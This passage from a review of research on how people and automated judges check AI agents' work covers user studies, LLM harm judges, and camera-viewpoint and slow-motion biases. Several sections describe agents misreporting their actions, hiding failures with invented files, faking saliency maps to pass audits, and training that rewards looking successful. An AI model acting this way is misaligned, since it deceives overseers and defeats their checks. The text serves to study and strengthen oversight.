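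In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at once with the agent: putting a Hawaiian pizza in an online cart, listing every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, and working out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Among attempts that didn't run out of time or hit technical problems, the person and the agent together got the pizza wrong in one of nine, the recipes in five of ten and the aquarium savings in ten of twelve.

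The one pizza error came from a participant who also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent reported in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The participant relied on that account instead of checking the browser, which was on the same screen and showed only two items in the cart. A record of the agent's input might have shown whether the agent had misread the cart or never looked at it.

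The aquarium errors were harder to see. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. Only two people in the study noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, and one of them knew only because the agent asked. Screenshots don't help much with these errors, because the reviewer has to notice that a price or a question is missing from them.

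Many participants looked only at the final result, or opened the trace only when the result seemed odd. One saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided to trust it anyway. Others complained that the text and screenshots were long and repetitive. More participants preferred the visual parts of the display than preferred the text, but the study didn't test whether pictures helped them find more errors. It also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the errors a better display would have prevented.

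### Three shorter displays

For the second study, the researchers designed three summaries of a finished run:

- The *flowchart* showed the agent's main actions in order.
- The *citation* display explained the answer in a short text with links to screenshots.
- The *specification* listed what a correct answer had to satisfy, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met, followed by the assumptions the agent had made.

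All three displays came with highlighted screenshots, and the full Magentic-UI trace was always available. Twelve people took part, eight of whom had been in the first study. They judged nine answers, three with each display, and two of every three answers were wrong.

| Display | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
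| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The specification did best, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct verdicts out of 23, so the gap between the flowchart and the specification has a margin of error of about 28 points, slightly more than the gap. Each display also had its own set of tasks, so the specification may have had easier ones. People also spent longer with the specification and went back to the full trace eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citation display.

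Participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's steps made sense. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right site and searched the staff directory, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still misread a page. A flowchart of the deleted-folder case would also look sensible, because it would show the agent listing the folders, deleting a large old one and checking the free space.

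Some screenshots in this study differed from the agent's input. When Magentic-UI had captured a page before it finished loading, or the agent had cited text without scrolling down to it, the researchers took a new screenshot by hand to show participants the information the agent had used. This made the answers easier to check, but it hid the difference between what the agent had received and what a person would see on the page.

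### Faster, but no better at finding errors

The third study tested an improved specification against the standard Magentic-UI display. The new version linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant text and screenshots, and distinguished requirements the agent had failed to meet from those it had found no information about. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each display. They could use the web freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. Half of the answers were wrong.

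The published averages imply the counts in the first two rows below.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1 to 7) | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| Confidence when missing an error | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.0 | 4.7 |

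Overall accuracy rose from 73% with the standard display to 77% with the new one, but people caught the same number of wrong answers with both. The improvement came entirely from two right answers that people had rejected with the standard display. People caught errors about 40 seconds faster with the new display, although the 95% confidence interval includes zero.

The rise in confidence is the more worrying result. With the standard display, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less confident than people who accepted a right one, so a manager could have used confidence to decide which answers needed a second check. With the new display, the two groups were about equally confident. The increase in confidence among people who missed an error was large, but its confidence interval only just excludes zero.

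The researchers made the ticks and highlights by hand, based on the agent's own account. If the trace wrongly stated that the agent had met a requirement, the display showed a tick beside that requirement. The new display repeated some of the agent's mistakes in a more convincing form, even though the screenshots contained evidence against them. An automatic version might make these mistakes more or less often.

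The study tested a way of guiding people through evidence that both groups had. Both displays included screenshots, so the study can't show whether seeing them helped.

### Rebuilding the pages behind an answer

HANSEL, the system that Zhang and colleagues built for checking web agents, leaves out most of the trace and restores the parts that matter. It works in three steps:

1. Software groups consecutive steps at the same web address into a page. If the agent comes back to an address later, that counts as another page.
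2. A language model receives the user's question, the agent's answer and the trajectory. It picks the pages the answer rests on, and the facts or settings on each page that the user should check, such as a search location or a sort order.
3. For each chosen page, software opens the live website inside HANSEL, repeats the agent's clicks, scrolling and filter choices, and highlights the chosen details in red.

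The user can then work on the page directly. In the case where an agent looked for student apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit, the user can change the location and keep the agent's other filters.

Zhang and colleagues tested the selection on 96 runs in which people had labelled the pages that mattered. The model chose 227 pages, including 182 of the 211 labelled ones. Annotators accepted 446 of the 532 details it highlighted. Some of the others came from the model's reasoning and weren't visible on the page.

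The selection can also reveal that an answer has no support. One agent had to find the wheelchair-accessible bar closest to a museum in Philadelphia, and in its reasoning it cited "domain knowledge" instead of a web page. HANSEL would have no page to show for that answer, so the user could see that it needed checking.

HANSEL's instructions tell the model to leave out abandoned plans and blocked pages, which rarely help someone checking an apartment's price but might be what an auditor needs. For example, if the agent tried to get into someone else's account and reached a login page, the display could omit that attempt.

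Because HANSEL revisits the live site, a rebuilt page may also no longer match the one the agent saw. Suppose an agent finds the cheapest apartment on Monday and a cheaper one appears on the site on Tuesday. On Wednesday, a user would see the cheaper apartment under the agent's filters and could easily conclude that the agent had missed it. A site could also correct a wrong price after the agent had relied on it, which would make a reasonable answer look careless. Putting a dated copy of the agent's input beside the live page would let the user tell whether the agent made a mistake or the page changed later.

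### What people did with the rebuilt pages

Fourteen people from a large research university used HANSEL for four tasks and a simpler interface for four others. The simpler interface gave the agent's answer and links to the pages it had visited. Both interfaces also showed the agent's actions step by step. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. Participants had up to five minutes to accept each answer or replace it with their own.

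When people ended with the right answer, they took an average of 130 seconds with HANSEL and 168 seconds without it. The time saved was about the same when the researchers included people who got it wrong. People also found the work less demanding with HANSEL.

Participants ended with the right answer in 82% of trials with HANSEL and 75% without it. The difference, four trials out of 56, was not statistically significant. When the agent was wrong, people found the right answer in 19 of 28 trials with HANSEL and 17 of 28 without it, so even with HANSEL, about a third of the agent's errors led to a wrong final answer. People had to both notice an error and correct it within five minutes, so these figures may understate how often they noticed errors.

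Screen recordings show that people using the simpler interface often spent time repeating the agent's search in a separate browser, and some started there without looking at the agent's work. Among trials that ended correctly, people finished without leaving the interface in only 2 of 42 with the simpler interface, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL.

Repeating a search takes time, but it provides an independent check. Some people using HANSEL checked only that the agent had taken the steps they expected, and accepted the answer without checking whether those steps were right. Average confidence rose from 4.82 to 6.05 on a seven-point scale, a much clearer change than the change in accuracy. Accuracy didn't fall, so people may have been right to feel somewhat more confident, but the study was too small to tell how much confidence was justified.

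### Stepping in while the agent works

The users in those studies looked at the work after it was finished, when it may be too late to prevent harm. *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared, with 48 participants, four ways of supervising an agent as it worked on live websites. The strategies differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved.

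Agents took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not help people as much with correcting such actions once they were visible. Participants' accounts suggest that people needed both the right controls and the ability to recognise, while the agent was still working, that a risky moment needed their judgement.

A plan can prevent some mistakes, but the agent usually writes it before observing much. The animation studio's employee might approve a plan to find and remove old caches. If the agent then found a lock file showing that a folder was in use, the lock file would not be in the approved plan. The employee would need to see it before the deletion and understand why it mattered.

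The strategies changed both how the agent behaved and how people supervised it, so people using different strategies faced different problems. The comparison is useful for choosing how to work with an agent, but it doesn't isolate the effect of showing people what the agent observed.

### Programmers and planted faults

Reviewers can also have all the evidence they need but fail to find or understand it. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who knew Python. Each person did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In the other four, the experimenters had planted a fault, which the supplied tests detected in two tasks and missed in two (a *silent* fault). Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they knew that the tests covered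 only basic functions.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent faults. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they did not fix the fault, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. The researchers traced how far participants got in each task.

| Stage reached | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
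| Produced evidence that revealed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two faults without going through all of these stages.

One task involved a billing program that was supposed to subtract refunds but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily expose the fault, and neither would a sensible test of cancelled charges. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, people had evidence of this kind on their screens after producing it themselves, but they didn't realise what it meant and it didn't change their verdict. Reviewers, like agents, can receive information without using it.

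Most people did some checking, so telling reviewers to check more might achieve little. The larger problem was choosing a test that could expose a fault. Programming skill seemed to help: beginners fixed 17% of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. The faults also varied in difficulty. People fixed 75% of those in the billing task but only 8% in another.

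Participants wore glasses that tracked their fixations, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot. In the pooled results, people averaged 147 fixations a minute in tasks where they fixed the fault and 167 in tasks where they didn't. But the 16 people who fixed one silent fault and missed the other made about seven more fixations a minute in the task they got right. Fixation rate was therefore not a reliable sign of whether someone had understood the code. Time was more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on faults they recognised and 5.8 minutes on those they missed.

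A visible failure may make people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of the 24 silent faults that came right after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people had the second order of tasks, so the drop might be much smaller in a larger group.

The study varied whether the code was faulty and whether the tests revealed it. All participants had the same kinds of information about the agent's work, so the study didn't test whether seeing the agent's input would have helped. It did show that access to decisive evidence, here the faulty code itself, often isn't enough.

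### Automated judges that see different evidence

Experiments with language models as judges make it easier to change only the evidence, because the same model can assess the same run several times without remembering it. Setia, Neekhra and Gupta (2026), in *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, used this method to compare judges looking for harm. They kept the judging model and the definition of harm the same, and gave each judge one of three kinds of evidence:

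- The *trajectory judge* read a record of the agent's work, including its final message.
- The *state judge* couldn't see that record, but had tools for inspecting the files, websites or other surroundings the agent left behind.
- A third judge had both.

They also counted how many harms at least one of the first two judges caught. The table gives the results for three test environments. Agents worked with files in the first and a browser in the second. The third, OS-Harm, contains recorded desktop runs that people had already labelled as safe or unsafe.

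| | Total runs | Trajectory judge | State judge | Either of the two | One judge with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms caught: files | 44 | 30 | 39 | 41 | 40 |
| Harms caught: browser | 22 | 5 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Harms caught: OS-Harm | 61 | 41 | 39 | 47 | 42 |
| False alarms: harmless OS-Harm runs | 86 | 6 | 14 | 15 | 14 |

In the first two environments together, combining the separate verdicts caught 62 of 66 harms (94%), compared with 35 (53%) for the trajectory judge alone. The gap was widest in the browser, where the effect of a click is often less obvious than that of a command that deletes a file.

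The state judge also had limitations. In eight OS-Harm runs that only the trajectory judge caught, the harm was in following an instruction, and the agent didn't change its environment. In one file task, the state judge couldn't tell whether the agent had deleted a file or the file had never existed, although the trajectory contained the deletion command.

Combining the verdicts on OS-Harm caught six more harmful runs than the trajectory judge did, but raised false alarms from 6 to 15. The number of added false alarms for each additional harmful run caught could be much higher in everyday use, where harm is rarer than in a test. If 1% of 1,000 runs were harmful, the trajectory judge would catch about 6.7 of the ten harmful runs and flag 69 harmless ones. The combined verdicts would catch about 7.7 and flag 173, so people would have to look through roughly a hundred more harmless runs to find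 one more harmful run.

### Why one judge with everything did less well

A single judge given both kinds of evidence caught fewer harms than the combined verdicts in all three environments, but the differences in the first two were only one or two runs, and Setia and colleagues place no weight on them. On OS-Harm, the single judge caught 42 harms, only one more than the trajectory judge, and raised 14 false alarms, compared with the trajectory judge's 6.

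The researchers found a clearer difference in how thoroughly the judges searched. Across 150 OS-Harm runs, the state judge used its tools an average of 24.1 times per run, while the judge that also had the trajectory used them 12.6 times, even though both had the same tools and the same limit on effort. People might also investigate less when given an account of what happened, as some HANSEL users seemed to, but this experiment tested only language models.

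The wording of the agent's account can also influence the verdict. In a small test, the researchers kept the agent's command and its effects identical but changed how the task described them. The trajectory judge caught four of six harms when the task asked the agent to confirm that it had followed the rules, but only one when the task also said the action was authorised. The state judge caught all six in both cases. Six runs are too few to rule out chance, but the result gives developers a reason to collect one verdict from a judge that hasn't read the agent's account.

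### Resulting state is not observation

The most helpful evidence in this experiment was the resulting state, which is different from what the agent observed. Setia and colleagues give the invented example of an agent that emails slides to a group, as the user asked, when the group includes an address outside the company. A judge who looks up the group's members can see that confidential material may have leaked, but the agent may never have received the membership list.

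For the same reason, a state judge could correctly report that the studio lost a night of work, but the report wouldn't show whether the agent meant to cause the loss.

The trajectory judge didn't have the agent's full observations either. On OS-Harm, it received the agent's written reasoning at each step and a description of the final screen, but not the screenshots the agent acted on. The comparison therefore supports checking the outcome separately from the agent's account, but it doesn't measure how much showing a judge the agent's input would help.

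A judge that inspects the state can also receive an incomplete view of it. *AJ-Bench* (2026) tests judges that inspect the environment after a run to decide whether the agent completed its task. It warns them that an accessibility tree may be cut short and instructs them to look for the missing part instead of guessing its contents.

### The same record in a different order

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the arrangement of evidence matters. Its benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three sets of 100 software cases. The most relevant set comes from real coding sessions in which a user objected to a decision the agent had made. A language model reads the session up to just before the objection, then must name the decision the user should check and cite the evidence for it. In one example, an agent's clean-up routine might delete saved data that the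 user wanted to keep.

Eight models each read the record in two forms. The first was the original sequence of messages, commands and results. For the second, software that didn't use a language model grouped the same material by task, linked each request to the actions and responses that followed, and kept the original order within each task.

On average, the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence in 50.5% of cases with the original record and 56.4% with the reorganised one. All eight models improved on this measure, and seven also got better at naming the decision the user should check. The gains were modest. Every case contained a decision worth checking, so these scores don't measure how often a model would interrupt a user needlessly.

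In a closer analysis of three of the models, the share of cases with a correct citation fell from 67% for the shortest third of the original records to 42% for the longest third. Reorganising the longest records raised the share for those records by about 11 percentage points. Like the people who used Magentic-UI, language models can miss evidence in a long record.

### What each comparison changed

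To measure the value of an agent's observations, researchers have to give two groups of reviewers the same material except for those observations. The studies above mostly varied something else between groups.

| Study | What differed between conditions | Does it isolate the effect of observations? |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, final study | Checklist, highlights and links | No, because both displays had screenshots |
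| Zhang and colleagues | Selected pages, restored settings, highlights and direct use of the page | No, because these changed together |
| Chen and colleagues | Division of work and level of involvement | No, because the agent's behaviour changed too |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Presence and visibility of a fault | No |
| Setia and colleagues | Agent's record, resulting state or both | No, but it isolates the source of evidence for automated judges |
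| Sun and colleagues, coding sessions | Order and grouping of one record | No, but it isolates the arrangement for automated judges |
| Shayegani and colleagues (2025) | Accessibility tree present or absent | Yes, for automated judges only |

The test by Shayegani and colleagues, described at the start, was small and used automated judges. The HANSEL study is the closest to such a test with people. HANSEL's users saw pages with the agent's filters and search terms restored, while the comparison group had to restore them by hand. The time HANSEL's users saved could have come from the restored pages, from having fewer pages to read, or from the red highlights, which participants rated the most useful feature.

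## Ways a display can mislead reviewers

An accurate display can still lead reviewers to a wrong verdict. In the 2026 studies, some displays made people more confident without helping them catch more errors. Other problems are harder to notice. Much of the evidence about them comes from police and sports video, which psychologists have used to test how the same event looks from different cameras and at different playback speeds.

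### Information the agent received but did not use

A reviewer who sees a lock file in the studio's listing can easily conclude that the agent knew the folder was in use. But the agent may have received that line without using it.

Police investigators have a similar problem with body cameras, which often record a field 120 degrees wide or more. Calibre Press' *The Case for Delaying Video Review in Officer-Involved Critical Incident Investigations* (2026) warns that reviewers often assume officers saw and processed everything in the frame. Calibre Press writes for police officers, who have an interest in that argument, but an experiment gives it some support. *Functional field of view differences between visual search behavior and body-worn camera* (2024) tracked the eyes and heads of 44 officers during a use-of-force exercise. It didn't test what reviewers assume, but it found low correlations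 between the officers' eye cameras and the position of their body cameras, so the body camera was a poor guide to where an officer was looking.

A display of an agent's input can lead reviewers to assume that the agent used everything in it. This is like assuming that a person noticed everything in view, although a neural network has no peripheral vision and would miss things for different reasons. The mistake is easy to spot in a written verdict, where the reviewer states that the agent "saw" or "knew" something and the only evidence is that the input contained it. A review form could ask separately whether the information reached the agent and whether the agent used it. Reviewers would leave the second answer blank until someone had tested it by changing the information and rerunning the step.

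### The agent's point of view

A display of what an agent observed usually shows the scene from the agent's position, and viewpoint can affect judgements of intent. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent* (Turner, Caruso and colleagues, 2019) compared body cameras, which film from the officer's chest, with dashboard cameras, which film the officer from outside.

In the first experiment, 250 people watched either body camera or dashboard camera footage of three real police incidents. They rated the officers' actions as less intentional in the body camera footage (5.10 on a seven-point scale) than in the dashboard camera footage (5.61), a modest difference of 0.43 standard deviations. The effect on recommended punishment was larger, at 0.76. In two more experiments, both types of camera filmed staged scenes of one person bumping into another, and the body camera footage again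 led to lower ratings of intent.

Turner and colleagues first considered whether viewers were siding with the person whose view they shared. Ratings did not change when people were told to imagine the officer's thoughts, or told that the officer had hurt an innocent person. A better explanation was that body cameras show less of the person wearing them. In 393 police videos the researchers analysed, the officer was visible for an average of 37% of the time in body-camera footage and 54% in dashboard-camera footage. To test this explanation, they filmed people doing obviously deliberate things, such as kicking over a bin.

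| Footage of a deliberate act | Average intent rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Body camera, actor's body out of sight | 4.97 |
| Body camera, arms or feet visible | 6.46 |
| Camera showing the whole person | 6.40 |

Here the researchers knew that the acts were intentional, so we can tell that the footage without a visible body led people to underestimate intent. Adding the actor's name and photograph in a later experiment barely corrected this, so people seem to need to see the movement itself.

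Nobody knows the correct rating of intent for a real incident. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the dashboard camera could make officers look more deliberate than they were. When two groups of reviewers see the same run from different viewpoints and disagree about intent, their disagreement shows that viewpoint matters but not which group is right.

Showing both views may help. In *Look there!* (2019), Jones, Crozier and Strange also found that body-camera footage made people more lenient, and that adding a third-person view reduced the effect in some circumstances. Jones (2018) describes research on filmed police interrogations. People who saw the detective and the suspect equally in the frame judged the interrogation much like people who had only read a transcript.

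### Slow motion

Stepping through a recording frame by frame helps a reviewer see details that are easy to miss at full speed, but it may also make a quick reaction look like a considered choice. Caruso, Burns and Converse tested whether slow motion has this effect in four experiments with 1,610 people, using footage of a fatal shooting during a robbery and of violent tackles in American football (*Slow Motion Increases Perceived Intent*, 2016).

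People who saw the shooting in slow motion were more likely to think the robber had meant to kill. They also felt he had more time to assess the situation, rating it 69 out of 100 compared with 55 at regular speed, according to Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #64*. The researchers then used individual verdicts to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people for each speed. Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016) reports that 39 juries would have started out unanimous for conviction at regular speed, compared with 150 in slow motion.

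That nearly fourfold increase comes from a much smaller change in how individual jurors vote. If each juror independently votes to convict with probability $p$, a jury of 12 is unanimous with probability $p^{12}$, so the two results correspond to $p$ of about 76% and 85%. An agent's behaviour usually has one reviewer, so the nine-point difference is the relevant figure.

Chicago Booth's *Viewing video in slow motion makes action appear more intentional* reports that telling people how much time had really passed, or showing them the video at both speeds, reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

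Later results differ on how general the effect is. Hüttner, Sperl and Schroeger (2023), in *Slow motion bias*, showed people four basketball fouls at full, half and quarter speed. Quarter speed raised ratings of intent by 0.48 standard deviations among the 40 people in the planned analysis, and by 0.28 among all 102 who took part. Half speed had no clear effect. Some participants saw a label giving the speed of each clip, but slow motion raised their ratings just as much. People also recognised more of the fouls in slow motion, so a ban on slow replay would mean missing some.

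Slow motion may sway professional referees less. In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* (Mather and Breivik, 2020), 80 elite English officials judged 60 incidents. They called 54% of them deliberate in slow motion and 56% at normal speed, a difference that could easily be chance. Slow motion made them judge the most serious fouls more severely and the middling ones less severely, which could even be an improvement. But each clip lasted six seconds at either speed, so the slow version showed much less of the play before and after the contact. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials*, an earlier study of referees, found that slow motion raised the odds of a more severe punishment.

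Football's rule-makers advise officials to use slow motion for facts, such as where two players made contact, and normal speed for judging how forceful an offence was or whether a handball was an offence. Reviewers of game-playing agents could likewise use single frames to establish what happened and watch a normal-speed replay before judging intent.

### Why these findings may not apply to AI agents

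All of these experiments asked people to judge other people. The results may also apply when people judge AI agents, but that is a conjecture, and there are specific reasons to doubt it.

The viewpoint effect seems to depend on seeing a body move. A browser agent has no body, so a reviewer of its screenshots sees at most a cursor and click marks. Those marks might work like the visible arms in the police study, or they might have no effect. An accessibility tree is text, so it has no camera angle. People may also start with different assumptions about software than about other people, and be slower to see intent in it or quicker to see malice.

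The slow-motion effect depends on the viewer believing that the actor had more time to think. A person with four seconds to act can usually consider more than a person with one, but an Atari agent's network does the same amount of computation for each action however slowly the game is replayed. A language model can write several paragraphs of reasoning in a few seconds. A reviewer could therefore misjudge how long the agent had to think at any replay speed, including the original one. A log of how much reasoning the agent wrote before each action would be more informative than the elapsed time.

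Developers could easily test the conjecture by randomly assigning reviewers to different viewpoints or speeds for the same runs. Until someone does, the human studies justify checking for these effects, but developers can't use them to correct reviewers' ratings.

### Steps that look reasonable

In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people who accepted wrong answers from a web agent often said that its steps made sense. Sensible steps are useful evidence only if wrong answers are less likely to have them. Suppose 95% of an agent's right answers come with steps that look sensible, and so do 90% of its wrong ones. A reviewer who thought an answer had a 50% chance of being right should raise that to only 51% after seeing sensible steps, but most people would probably raise it much further.

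*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on why people rely too much on such displays. One cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. Another is *anchoring*, in which people who see the system's answer before forming their own are more likely to agree with it. An explanation can strengthen both, because it gives people a reason to agree and they rarely examine its details. People under a heavy workload also tend to judge whether something sounds right, which is quicker than checking it carefully. Studies in the review found that people took fluent writing, or just the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. A screenshot link beside every claim could reassure people in the same way, even if they never opened the links.

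People may also overestimate how much they understand. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about their use of AI agents. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents did, and 67.0% said they checked reasoning, logs or trajectories. Yet 62.6% had doubts about whether agents were really taking the actions they claimed, so at least 41 of the 115 both reported full understanding and had these doubts. Almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent, and one said it covered "only observable things".

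To detect the problem, Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for reviewers who spend less and less time on each decision while approving just as often, or who spend no longer on complicated work than on simple work. They also recommend having reviewers write down their own view before they see the agent's, and asking them at risky moments what evidence would change their minds. However, people may dislike systems that make them think harder. This is a position paper, and Mitchell and colleagues did not test any of these suggestions on agents.

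Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations and fuller logs, though necessary, won't solve the problem on their own, because a tired or unskilled reviewer can't make good use of them. If so, developers may improve review more by shortening reviewers' shifts than by adding another panel to the display.

### Moments that somebody else picked

Most reviewers see only part of a run, so their verdict depends on who or what chose that part. A rule that flags dangerous commands would show the studio's deletion but not the earlier listing that showed the lock file. A model that picks the important steps could leave out the listing as routine, particularly if it is the same model as the agent and also fails to recognise what a lock file means. A person who picks the steps after the accident will probably include the lock file but may leave out the dozens of similar files that the agent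 had correctly ignored.

Reviewers also choose what to look at. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 people answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 31.8% focused on which file a request named and 25.2% on the command or title. About three-quarters looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. That is a sensible use of limited time, but it leaves less attention for requests to read, and agents often go wrong by misreading something. Some material never reaches reviewers. One interviewee said it was impossible to see what an agent's sub-agents (helpers that do parts of its task) were doing or what instructions they had.

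Drawing attention to part of a single frame can also mislead reviewers. Jones notes that people tend to attribute a larger causal role to whatever holds their attention. A red box around a warning might therefore make reviewers think that the warning explains the agent's action, when the developer only meant to help them find the warning.

A display can reduce these problems by marking where it has left out steps, letting reviewers open them, and including some steps chosen at random. If a fault affects 5% of an agent's steps, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one affected step. Random steps are much less useful for finding a single decisive moment. If a display shows five random steps from a 60-step run, it will leave that moment out 92% of the time. Finding it still requires searching the input behind the harmful action.

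### Explanations made to look innocent

So far the display has misled people without anyone intending it, but researchers have shown that saliency maps for image classifiers can be faked. In some experiments, they altered an image too slightly for people to notice, which moved the highlighted area without changing the classifier's answer. In others, they retrained the network to give nearly the same answers with different maps.

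A simple invented case shows how this is possible. An agent scores scanned job applications, and its score $f$ depends only on the applicant's age, $z$, so that $f = z$. A gradient map would highlight the age. Now take two pixels, $a$ and $b$, in the blank margin of the box for work experience. They are the same white on every real form. The developer changes the formula to

$$f' = z + 100(a - b).$$

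Since $a$ and $b$ are always equal, every applicant gets the same score as before. But the gradient is 1 for age and has magnitude 100 for each of the two pixels. If the display scales its colours to the largest value, age almost disappears and the work experience box is highlighted, so the agent would appear to an auditor to rely on experience.

A developer can also manipulate the results of explanation methods that alter the input and rerun the model. Blurred or blacked-out inputs look unlike real ones, so the developer can train a model to recognise them and behave well only on them. Researchers have built models that discriminate on real data but appear fair when tested with some of these explanation methods.

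In both cases, the deception depends on inputs that never occur in practice. An auditor can therefore replace the applicant's age with another realistic age, leave the rest of the form alone and compare the scores. In the example, $a$ and $b$ remain equal, so the comparison shows the full effect of age. Disagreement between such a test and the map is the best sign of a faked map, though a merely poor saliency method could also cause it. The demonstrations required control over the image or the training. An outside attacker may not have that control, but a company that wants to pass an audit of its own agent would control both.

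A written explanation of what an agent did can mislead reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents hid failures by inventing files or substituting sources they had not been asked to use. They recommend checking summaries of a run against the raw log of actions.

### Training on what the display shows

If reviewers' ratings are used in training, the agent is rewarded for anything in the display that raises them. When reviewers see too little, this takes the form that Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, but a richer display also has features that make the agent's work look better than it is.

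Let $q$ be the true quality of a run and $b$ the amount by which the display makes it look better than it is, so that the rating is $r = q + b$. Suppose $q$ and $b$ vary independently from run to run and follow bell curves with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$. Of any advantage a run has over the average rating, the share that reflects real quality is, on average,

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_b^2}.$$

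Early in training, real quality might have a standard deviation of 2 and flattery a standard deviation of 1. The formula then gives 80%, so choosing highly rated runs mostly means choosing good ones. Later, if the agent does nearly all its tasks well, the standard deviation of real quality may fall to 0.5 while that of flattery stays at 1. The share then drops to 20%, and training mostly rewards looking good, even though the display and the reviewers haven't changed.

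Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could make this worse. Tired reviewers quickly approve fluent explanations, and developers count those approvals as successes. Training then makes the agent's plans smoother and easier to skim, so reviewers read carefully even less often. This can happen without anyone intending it. The agent might also learn which failures reviewers tend to notice. Mitchell and colleagues present the loop as a possibility and report no measurements of it in a deployed agent.

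The pressure is stronger the more the agent can influence the display. The agent can easily change its written reasoning and summaries. It has less control over a copy of its input recorded by separate software, although it still chooses which pages to open and which commands to run. There is no pressure if developers use the display only to investigate incidents and never train on reviewers' verdicts. Where automatic tests of the result exist, they can also counteract the pressure.

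As a precaution, developers can keep a second kind of display out of training and use it to check a sample of runs. If ratings rise on the training display but not on the second one, the agent is probably getting better at looking good. The check becomes somewhat less useful if developers keep discarding versions of the agent that fail it, because they are then selecting for agents that pass it.

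### Withholding observations distorts judgement too

Withholding the agent's observations to avoid these problems creates others. People who lack that evidence imagine what is missing instead of suspending judgement, as students did when they watched Fukuchi and colleagues' fruit-seeking agent. Training on action-only reviews also rewards agents for looking successful, which is how OpenAI's simulated robot learned to appear to grasp objects without doing so.

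In the last experiment by Turner and colleagues, 203 people eligible for jury service in Illinois read the police report on a real incident. An officer had knocked on a car window, and the startled driver sped off and crashed. Two of the three groups also saw footage, and the third saw no video.

| Evidence | Average intent rating | Would indict for assault | Would indict for aggravated battery |
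|---|---|---|---|
| Report only | 2.10 | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| Report and body camera | 3.09 | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Report and dashboard camera | 3.63 | 70.6% | 60.3% |

People who read only the report saw the least intent but were the most willing to indict. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that these readers may have imagined a different event from the one in the video. The report was therefore not a neutral baseline for judging whether the footage misled people.

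The deleted-folder example shows that either of two imperfect views can be the better choice. The table below uses the earlier figures to score three reviewers on the probability they give to a harmful aim. Each score is the average squared difference between that probability and the truth (1 if the aim is harmful, 0 if not), so lower is better. The first two reviewers wrongly assume that agents never miss a warning.

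| Reviewer | If agents miss no warnings | If agents miss one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Sees only that the agent deleted the folder | 0.130 | 0.116 |
| Also sees the log | 0.093 | 0.147 |
| Sees the log and knows how often agents miss warnings | 0.093 | 0.108 |

With these numbers, the log helps even a naive reviewer as long as agents miss fewer than about one warning in ten. Above that rate, the naive reviewer does better without the log, because with it they confidently accuse agents that never registered the warning. The reviewer who knows the miss rate has the best score in the last column, but can learn that rate only from tests of what the agent uses.

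## Testing a display before relying on it

A team can find out whether a display helps its own reviewers by asking them to judge runs whose faults the team already knows. Published studies can't show this, because they tested other agents and other reviewers. The test below uses the animation studio's agent, and its figures are invented unless they come from a named study.

### Choosing the judgement

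The studio might ask, "Did the agent delete the folder because it had a bad aim?", since "Is this agent safe?" is too broad to score. Someone who approves deletions would need a different question. The team should write down the question, the scoring and the smallest improvement worth having before collecting data. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) includes a checklist that also recommends registering the plan publicly, balancing task difficulty and running a pilot.

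### Building runs with known causes

The team needs *seeded faults*, errors it plants itself. To test judgements about the agent's aims, it also needs runs that look alike but have different causes.

| Kind of run | How the team makes it | How the team confirms the cause |
|---|---|---|
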